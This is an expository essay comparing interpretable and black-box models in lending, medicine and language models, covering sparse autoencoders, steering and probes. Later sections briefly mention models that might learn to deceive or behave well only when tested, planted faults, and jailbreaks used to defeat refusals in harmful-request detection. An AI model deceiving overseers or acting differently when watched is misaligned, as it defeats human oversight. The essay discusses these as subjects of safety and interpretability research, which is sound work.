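A lender may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. An additive model makes this easy, because each input's contribution to the score is a separate number. Suppose a model's constant is 1.5, and an applicant's short credit history contributes −0.9, large debts −0.6 and a steady job +0.3. The log odds of repayment are then 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 57%. If the lender requires 70%, the main reasons for refusal are the credit history and the debts. The applicant can also see that if the debts contributed nothing, the probability would be 71%, which is enough for the loan.

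The reasons read from an interpretable model are exactly the ones it used to make its prediction, while a post hoc explanation of a black box may not match what the model used. This advantage follows from the model's form, so it doesn't have to be shown in an experiment with users.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) cites a May 2022 notice from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about protecting the public from black-box credit models. At the time, American lenders had to give refused applicants specific reasons, and the notice applied this requirement to complex algorithms. Regulators can withdraw or replace such notices, so the requirements may have changed since then.

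People mostly assert, rather than show, that applicants benefit from more faithful reasons. Applicants want to know what to change, which means working backwards from the outcome they want. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) found that people shown a model's rules or weights were worse at such questions than at predicting the model's output. Equally accurate models can also give different reasons, and some reasons encourage applicants to game the model, as in the FICO example. A useful study would follow refused applicants who received different kinds of reasons and compare how many later get a loan and repay it.

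### Finding faults during development

Developers can read a model before anyone uses it, with more time and technical knowledge than most users have. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends using explanations to troubleshoot medical models. It suggests comparing the inputs that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to errors, and warns that the two groups may overlap. It does not measure how many more faults developers find this way. The cases of the New York electrical grid and of experts who edited medical models are encouraging, but they have no comparison group.

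Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the odd apartments for their experiments by reading their own model. They saw that it placed a high value on each bathroom and worked out which layouts it would overprice, which they say would have been harder with a black box. But showing participants the same coefficients made them less likely to correct the overpricing in a particular apartment. The researchers were looking for inputs that would break the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Future studies could measure the benefit for developers by planting faults in models and comparing teams given readable versions with teams given black boxes and the usual testing tools.

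## Can a model be relied on without being understood?

If clinical trials can justify using a drug that nobody fully understands, perhaps they can also justify using a black-box model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain how lithium stabilizes mood. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives paracetamol as another example, which people trust because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

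### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a model can be relied on without being understood. As *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) sets out his argument, medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why. Causal knowledge is so incomplete that explanations of why a tool should work are often misleading. Hospitals should therefore judge a model as they judge a drug, by what it does for patients, preferably in a randomised trial. If the model passes, its opacity is acceptable.

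The history of medicine supports the second step, because it includes treatments that did not work as expected even though any doctor could follow the explanation for them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was wrong. Another trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to protect them. The researchers stopped it early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying.

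Reading the rule in the asthma case exposed the danger without putting any patient at risk. A defender of testing can also say, rightly, that the mistake would have been to use the pneumonia model for admissions, a use nobody had tested. But a trial of that use would have exposed the danger by sending asthma patients home. Drug companies also screen a compound in the laboratory before they give it to patients, so even the comparison with drugs gives a good case for reading a model before its first trial.

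### Trusting a process that is usually right

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI and call the result computational reliabilism. In their example, a black box calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

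- checks of its results against known solutions and experimental data
- analysis of whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it
- a record of successes and failures in earlier uses
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency only moves the problem. If a second program explains the black box, doctors need a reason to believe that its explanation is correct, and it may be just as opaque as the first. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a rule list or a points score, because neither uses a second program to explain it.

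Their position on transparency is inconsistent. They write that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. Grote instead criticizes them for not saying how accurate or robust a model must be. By their formal definition, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has succeeded by luck. Grote objects that a model could meet this standard by slightly improving on a bad predecessor. If the old model was right 55% of the time, one that is right 57% of the time might qualify.

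Durán and Jongsma do not think a trustworthy prediction settles what to do. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

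### Solving the underlying problem directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people often want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and that they can often reach that goal in other ways. A lender, for example, can check for discrimination by comparing how often its model wrongly refuses applicants from different groups. Treating interpretability as the goal makes people overlook such solutions.

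Babic and colleagues make a similar argument about a patient whom a model places low in the queue for a kidney. They say the patient is owed a good reason for the ranking, such as other patients' greater need or better chance of a successful transplant, and that explaining the model's calculations would not provide one. They conclude that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and its results are morally justifiable.

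They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this system would trust it less, so understanding does not guarantee trust. But the example also shows why transparency is useful. A reader would see the rule about cars at once. Testing works best for problems people already suspect, so a statistical audit would find the rule only if somebody thought to compare patients by the car they drive.

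### How models differ from drugs

A drug is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on local cameras, records and patients. The difference is one of degree, since patients in ordinary care also differ from those in drug trials. Grote points out that a model can fail even in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many images impossible for it to grade. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

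Developers can also retrain a model after its trial. The trial tested only the old version, so nobody knows whether the result holds for the new one without another test. A readable score needs retesting too, but its users can at least see which points have changed.

Test data may also share the flaws of the training data. Grote describes models that detected covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Models that use these shortcuts would still score well when tested on more images from the same hospitals.

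*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives a more troubling example from 2016, when two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. But this check could not rule out a systematic difference between the two sets of photographs. If people in one set smiled more often, for example, the network could learn to detect smiles and would still fail on random labels.

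Durán concludes that high accuracy does not make a model reliable and that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal because of their face. He thinks transparency is little help, because knowing which features produced an output does not justify believing it. But he concedes in a footnote that an explanation might reveal that the network uses nothing scientifically relevant. If the network relied heavily on the curve of the mouth, a reader might well suspect that it was detecting facial expressions.

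Tests also provide little evidence about small groups. Suppose a trial of 4,000 patients includes 20 pregnant women whom the model rates as safe to send home, and all of them survive. Even if the true death rate for such women were 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of no deaths among 20. The trial therefore cannot rule out a serious danger to them, even if its overall result is precise.

Rudin's objection about data entry applies after testing, because staff who enter data carefully during a trial may make more mistakes in everyday use. If a readable score gives a man of 40 the points for being over 80, his doctor can see the error, while a black box shows only a surprisingly high risk. Hospitals that use a black box can reduce this problem by checking entries automatically or showing doctors the inputs, but a doctor who finds a wrong entry still can't tell how much it changed the prediction.

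The remedies for most of these problems involve more testing, such as local trials, new tests for each version and larger samples of small groups. These problems show that one good trial is not enough, but they don't show that reading a model can replace further testing.

### Do tests themselves depend on understanding?

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, objects more fundamentally that a test result means little without assumptions about the model. Infinitely many models fit any set of past observations, and their predictions for the next one differ. Newton's laws passed every test for two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. Statistical error bars do not cover this uncertainty because they are calculated as if the model's assumptions were true.

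Scorzato says scientists deal with the problem by comparing a theory with the other plausible theories. They can do this because good theories rely on few assumptions, which people can review. A deep network's predictions may depend on its starting weights and on details of its training, and nobody knows which details matter. A full list of its assumptions would have to include all these weights and details, possibly billions of numbers. Scorzato concludes that estimates of a model's reliability become less plausible as its assumptions become more complex.

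He defines interpretability as the simplicity of these assumptions. A physics simulation can be interpretable in this sense even if only a computer can do the calculations, as long as a few known equations determine the results. Logistic regression does well by this standard because the choice of inputs and the data determine the best weights. Random forests are more sensitive to the details of training, but they also use a limited set of well-defined inputs. A hospital can therefore say which patients such a model covers, such as adults whose blood pressure is within a certain range, and withhold predictions for everyone else. The range of images that a network can handle is much harder to specify, because nobody knows exactly which features it uses.

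This argument supports models with a few measured inputs more than readable models. A random forest that uses twelve laboratory values is a black box, but it would have much of the advantage Scorzato describes. He also accepts that a model's reliability matters less when someone checks each result independently, as when chemists test a network's drug candidates.

Scorzato does not show that simple assumptions can replace a trial. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from knowing whether it represents the world correctly.

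### The appeal of simple models in medicine

Grote considers interpretable models the most promising approach for medicine, but with reservations. He distinguishes strongly interpretable models, such as regressions and small decision trees, from moderately interpretable ones, which combine a deep network with readable parts. He doubts that strongly interpretable models can match the best networks on medical images.

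Grote's main example of the moderate kind is a 2021 system for breast X-rays, which Rudin helped to develop. It compares the edge of a lesion with examples it has learned and shows the doctor the match. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it is unclear how the system compares with an unrestricted network, or whether it helps doctors make fewer mistakes. He also questions how much it matters whether developers build such a display into the last layers of a network or add it afterwards.

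Even if an accuracy gap remains, Grote would choose a model whose behaviour is well understood and stable over one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. Most people would agree, but this is a reason to choose readable models only if they are the stable ones. When the re-arrest models were moved between Florida and Kentucky, the readable ones lost accuracy too, so they give little support for that assumption.

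### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Reliabilists now ask for a broader range of evidence. Durán groups this evidence into a model's technical performance, the scientific practice around the model and the social process by which experts come to accept it. He has also moved further from requiring transparency. He and Jongsma called it necessary in 2021, but his 2025 definition of a justified result omits it.

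Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply reliabilism to a person and a model working together. They ask whether the pair has a record of complementarity, meaning that it does better than either alone. They treat such a record as one piece of evidence among several, because a pair can do better together and still be inaccurate, slow or unfair to some groups. They also propose a checklist for reporting the other evidence, including whether performance holds up after updates to the model. This partly answers Grote's complaint that reliabilism is vague.

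Babic and colleagues defend trusting models without understanding them, but they favour linear models and decision trees for critical decisions where these are feasible. Rudin accepted some uses of black boxes in her 2026 interview. The two sides therefore disagree less about tables of patient data than about images and text, for which simple models are often unavailable.

### A hospital chooses between two models

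Consider an example in which all the numbers are invented. A hospital wants early warning of patients who will deteriorate within a day. It treats 20,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them deteriorate. It can buy a black-box model or use a readable score that adds up points for six measurements. Each would flag 2,000 patients a year. Based on tests elsewhere, the black box should catch 800 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorate, and the score should catch 770. The table divides those 1,000 patients by which model flags them and shows how many the nurses would notice without any model.

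| Who flags the patient | Patients who deteriorate | Nurses would notice anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 720 | 500 |
| Only the black box | 80 | 50 |
| Only the score | 50 | 10 |
| Neither model | 150 | 40 |

The hospital should first test whether the black box is more accurate on its own patients. It can run both models for a year without showing anyone the predictions. The comparison depends on the 130 patients whom only one model flags. If the models were equally good, a split as uneven as 80 to 50 would occur only about 1% of the time. After three months the split might be 20 to 12, which could easily be chance.

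The harm from a model's errors depends on whether anyone else catches them. The black box would flag 800 patients and the nurses would notice 50 that it missed, for a total of 850. The score would flag 770 and the nurses would notice 90 that it missed, for a total of 860. The less accurate model gives the better result because the nurses notice more of the patients it misses. Both combinations catch more patients than the nurses or the model alone, so a yes-or-no test of complementarity could not show which is better. These totals assume that nurses act on every flag and stay as alert as before, which only a trial that shows them the predictions could confirm. That trial should also measure whether earlier warnings improve patients' health.

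Now suppose the nurses notice equal numbers of the patients each model misses, so the black box keeps its lead of 30 patients a year. The choice then depends on how often conditions change and how quickly the staff notice. For example, suppose the laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, and either model then misses 20 extra patients a month until someone fixes the problem. The staff might find the fault in the score after one month, because the points look wrong, but need four months with the black box. Each such fault would then add 60 more missed patients with the black box than with the score, so one fault every two years would cancel the black box's lead.

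Each month, the hospital could instead compare the black box's predictions with patients' outcomes. If this reveals the fault within two months, the number of additional patients affected falls to 20, and the black box remains the better choice unless such faults occur more than three times every two years. Whether a hospital should choose a black box can therefore depend on how well it monitors its models.

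## Does the claim hold for language models?

Unlike the hospital, a company that wants software to summarise contracts has no readable model to compare with a black box, because no scorecard or GAM can perform this task. It needs a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To compute these probabilities, it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each layer.

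Anyone who runs the model can print these numbers, but they don't have labels like the columns of a medical table, and few have a single meaning. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that when he and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first looked inside language models, they found some neurons that stood for one word or concept, but the vast majority mixed many. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, say this mixing, known as superposition, is a normal result of training, which pushes a network to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

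People can't read a language model as a whole, so researchers either look for readable parts in a trained model or train a model to have them. The claim then becomes that readable parts help people control the model, predict its behaviour on new inputs, or find its faults. Most of the evidence comes from the first approach. Its explanations are post hoc, so Rudin's worry that such explanations misdescribe the model applies here too.

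### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first using only a few active features at a time. If x is the list of activations for one token at one layer, the SAE calculates

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h has one number for each feature, and x̂ is the copy of x. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

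‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and λ controls how strongly the loss penalises the use of features. Each feature has its own column v in W_D, which is a direction in activation space. In an invented example, the activations for "cake" might be roughly 6 times a "baking" direction plus 2 times a "celebration" direction, with all other features at zero.

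People or another language model name the features after they are found. Amodei says Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its commercial models, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

Researchers can also use a feature to change what the model writes. In steering, they add the feature's direction to the activations while the model is running:

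x_steered = x + α · m · v

Here m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its highest observed value, and α sets the strength. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's output mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

### Do more readable features give better control?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more readable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs, six sparsity levels and three language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Every SAE had about 16,000 features.

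To score readability, a language model read examples of text that activated a feature, wrote a description, and used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. To score steering, the researchers took 100 features from each SAE and steered the model with each one while it answered ordinary instructions. They chose the strength α on five instructions and tested it on five others. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

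3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A low score on any one criterion pulls this mean down sharply. For example, an answer that is full of references to cake and follows the instruction but is gibberish gets 2, 2 and 0, so its steering score is 0.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE was therefore better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This weakly supports the tendency reading.

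The link depended on how many features were active at once. Each row of the table covers 15 SAEs.

| Active features per token | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Only the sparsest SAEs show a clear link. Among SAEs of equal sparsity, the correlation averages 0.17, and its interval includes zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparsity affects both scores.

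Steering generally worked poorly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues suspected that most features hardly affect the output. To find the ones that do, they amplified each feature and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the features that caused large changes raised the average scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report a 52.5% improvement over the best earlier way of choosing features, although the average scores they give for the three models imply about 30%. Some of the gain may be luck, since they tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

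They conclude that the link between readability and steering vanishes among the most effective features. They base this on a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's readability and its percentage gain from choosing features, which doesn't measure how well the chosen features steer. Suppose choosing features raises a readable SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and an unreadable one's from 0.10 to 0.30. The unreadable SAE has the larger percentage gain, 200% against 100%, but the readable one still steers better. So the result shows that readability does not predict how much an SAE gains from better selection, but it leaves open whether readability predicts the final steering score.

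The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the readable features within one SAE steer better than the unreadable ones. Readability and steering are probably only loosely connected, because the readability score measures whether people can tell what activates a feature, while steering depends on what the feature does to the output. For example, a feature might be active on every recipe but have almost no effect on the next word.

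### Claims about parts and the evidence for them

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often describe the parts of language models in stronger causal terms than their experiments support. They apply Pearl's three levels to the inside of the model. Suppose researchers can tell from the activations in one layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request. This is an association, and an earlier layer might influence both. If changing the activations makes refusals more common, the researchers have shown the effect of an intervention on the prompts they tried. Changing another part of the model might have the same effect, and the intervention may fail against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). A counterfactual claim would be that the chatbot would have refused one particular request if its activations had been different. Supporting this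 claim requires a causal model of what else would have stayed the same.

The table lists the three methods that Joshi and colleagues match to claims in their main comparison, plus probes and steering, which they discuss separately.

| Method | What researchers would like to conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are a unique set of concepts | One sparse set of directions copies the training activations well |
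| Automatic description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Probe: a classifier trained on activations | The model computes with the concept | The activations contain information about the concept |
| Circuit discovery: finding a group of parts behind a behaviour | This group is a key cause of the behaviour | Disabling the group changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
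| Steering | The direction is the model's own variable for the concept | Adding the direction changes the output |

If the honest texts in a dataset are also always formal, a feature that is active on them could be called "honesty" or "formality". To tell which name is right, researchers would need honest texts that are informal or formal texts that are dishonest, rather than more of the same, just as the analyst of drownings needed data on the heat. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure, so a high readability score does not prove that a feature means anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) share this doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and point to a growing number of negative results from using SAEs for practical tasks.

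Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common overstatement is. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level of causal evidence than the method provides. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused. A language model did most of the annotation. When the researchers had 43 of the claims checked against the papers, 16% needed corrections, mostly about where in the paper the claim appeared. Seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. Claims hedged with "may" were also counted as if they were unhedged.

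Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as proof that the findings are untrustworthy. In one of their own examples, a paper described its results in language too strong for its methods, yet several groups have replicated those results. The pilot study is evidence about wording, and Joshi and colleagues' argument about methods does not depend on it. That argument limits the claim that interpretability helps people check a model, because a feature's label may be a guess.

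### Can a look inside predict what a model will do?

A readable part of a model could help predict the model's behaviour without causing it, just as a barometer helps sailors predict storms without causing them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether patterns inside a model can predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "()))". They give different answers for "())(", which has two brackets of each type but closes one too early, and the researchers left all such strings out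 of training. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the strings left out, most models clearly followed either counting or nesting, and a few used only the first bracket.

The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. In some models, a head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. This was true among both two-layer and three-layer models. Attention patterns improved predictions of which models would apply the rule to new strings, even when the researchers already knew a model's training settings.

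To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Some of the heads had always put more weight on the positions that broke the rule, and models with these heads got worse at following the rule when they lost the pattern. The more common heads had changed their preference according to how the string ended. Although this pattern predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, models with these heads got better at following it when they lost the pattern.

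A second experiment used 79 models that turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first "do" or "does" gives the right answer for every training example, but the general rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary. Models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary usually learned the general rule, but removing this attention pattern had almost no effect.

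Li and colleagues also found that removing attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). So a part of a model may matter for unusual inputs even if disabling it changes nothing on ordinary ones.

This result supports the checking reading under distribution shift, where checks matter most. The researchers could learn what the patterns predicted because they had hundreds of models and knew how each one treated the new strings, but a company usually has one large model. Anyone who can write down "())(" can also give it to the model and see what happens. Looking inside is therefore worth the trouble only for situations that nobody can reproduce in a test, and in those situations nobody can confirm that the pattern still predicts anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge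 that their results come from artificial tasks with clear rules, and that individual heads may matter less in larger models.

### Explanations that go out of date

The explanation can also fail when the data change, even if the model copes. An SAE learns its directions from the activations that one collection of text produces. In May 2026, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, showed that other text can shift the activations towards directions the SAE covers poorly. They measure the mismatch as

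Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_SAE‖

where Π_new projects activations onto the main directions for the new text, and Π_SAE projects them onto the main directions of the SAE. They prove that the loss from using the SAE's directions instead of the best ones grows with Δ². In the simplest case, all activations lie along one direction. If new text rotates that direction by 30 degrees, Δ² is 0.5 and the old direction misses a quarter of the activations' squared length.

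Their remedy rotates the SAE's directions to fit about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text, then adjusts them to copy those activations better. This takes under three seconds on the two smaller models below. The table shows the results on prompts meant to provoke false statements. The removal score measures how much the model's output changes when researchers remove the explanation's 32 top-ranked features, so higher is better. The copying loss measures how much worse or better the model predicts text when the copy replaces its real activations, so it should be near zero. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it uses a layer's input to approximate the layer's output.

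| Model and explainer | Removal score, original | Removal score, adapted | Copying loss, original | Copying loss, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, transcoder | 0.737 | 0.963 | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 1.021 | 1.693 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

Adapting the explainers clearly improved them on the two small models, but the gain is tiny on Llama, by far the largest model. These comparisons also do not measure how much faithfulness the shift destroyed, because they compare the original explainer with the adapted one on new text, not with its own performance on familiar text. The mismatch is also not the whole problem. When Lim and colleagues only rotated the directions on GPT-2, Δ fell from 7.63 to 0, but the removal score dropped from 0.74 to 0.44.

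An outdated explanation could mislead a reader about what a model's features do. In one example, GPT-2 was about to predict "American", and the researchers examined the same three features with the original directions and the adapted ones. They added up how much the features favoured words for nationalities over other words. The total was −0.55 with the original directions, which suggests that the features worked against the answer, and +1.39 with the adapted ones, which suggests that they supported it. The features were equally active in both cases. Someone who relies on labels from one collection of text therefore has to check them again on the text the model now receives, just as the hospital has to retest its score.

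### What the laboratories expect

Amodei makes the best-known case for interpretability from inside an AI company, arguing that many risks of AI result from the opacity of models. For example, developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, and they can't trust its answer if they ask. They also find jailbreaks only by trial and error, and might be able to block them systematically if they could see inside the model. He wants something like an MRI scan for models, and says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

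This is the checking reading, applied to faults that testing may miss because the model could behave well whenever it is tested. Amodei admits there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". His main evidence that the gap is closing is an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and others searched for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He does not say whether the teams that used the tools did better than those that did not, and that comparison is needed to test the checking reading.

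In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar comparison on a different task, detecting harmful requests. They chose this task because they thought readable features might have an advantage there. A classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns, so it should stay more accurate on new data. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capitals.

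The uninterpretable model in this comparison was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations. It is as simple in form as a scorecard, but it is hard to read because its inputs have no names. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

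This counts directly against the tendency reading. The production reading does better, because the readable features helped the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too. The New York grid project left open whether the final model had to be readable once people had repaired the data. In this case, it did not. Even the repair may not have required an SAE, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods gave similar results in spotting accidental correlations and poor datasets.

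Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority, citing other negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models. They still expect SAEs to help with exploring mysterious failures. By December 2025 the change had become a general policy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where the team can measure its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the final goal. Nanda (2025) supports the move in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* by citing Anthropic's work on whether a model can tell that it is being tested, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. But the team did not abandon SAEs. In the same month, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a new set of open tools for other researchers that it describes as SAEs and transcoders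 for its Gemma 3 models.

Critics think the new policy will favour the wrong work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that competing black-box methods don't, so the research that survives will be whatever improves a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it would carry over to the real goal. But usefulness means a measurable gain, so anyone who claims it has to measure something. The harmful-request experiment partly answers the objection about proxies because it tested new jailbreaks, without which the 20 readable features would have looked like a success.

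### Training a model to be readable

The other approach is to build language models with readable parts from the start, as Guide Labs says it does. This could avoid the doubts about explanations added later, but the restrictions that make a model readable may also make it less capable. The loss in capability would be easy to express, for example as the extra computing power a readable model needs to predict text as well as an ordinary one.

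Seet and colleagues explain why making a model interpretable might reduce its performance. GAMs and decision trees are readable because they keep most inputs separate, while a large network lets features interact in complicated ways. They imagine a compromise, a tree that could use any function at each step but would be penalised for every complex interaction. It would be as flexible as the data required and no harder to read than necessary, but the number of possible functions would make it extremely slow to train. They also cite a method that penalises long connections between neurons, which made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance. It was tested only on small tasks, so the results are little evidence about language models.

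Seet and colleagues propose changing the hardware. Current chips exchange information so easily that designers have no reason to keep computations separate. On machines with slower connections and more capable individual units, more of a model's computation would have to happen locally, where people could find it. Seet and colleagues argue for this by analogy, without training a language model. They expect such machines to compete on smaller datasets, whereas language models learn from enormous ones. They also doubt that companies would accept weaker models for interpretability alone, but hope that lower energy use would persuade them to switch.
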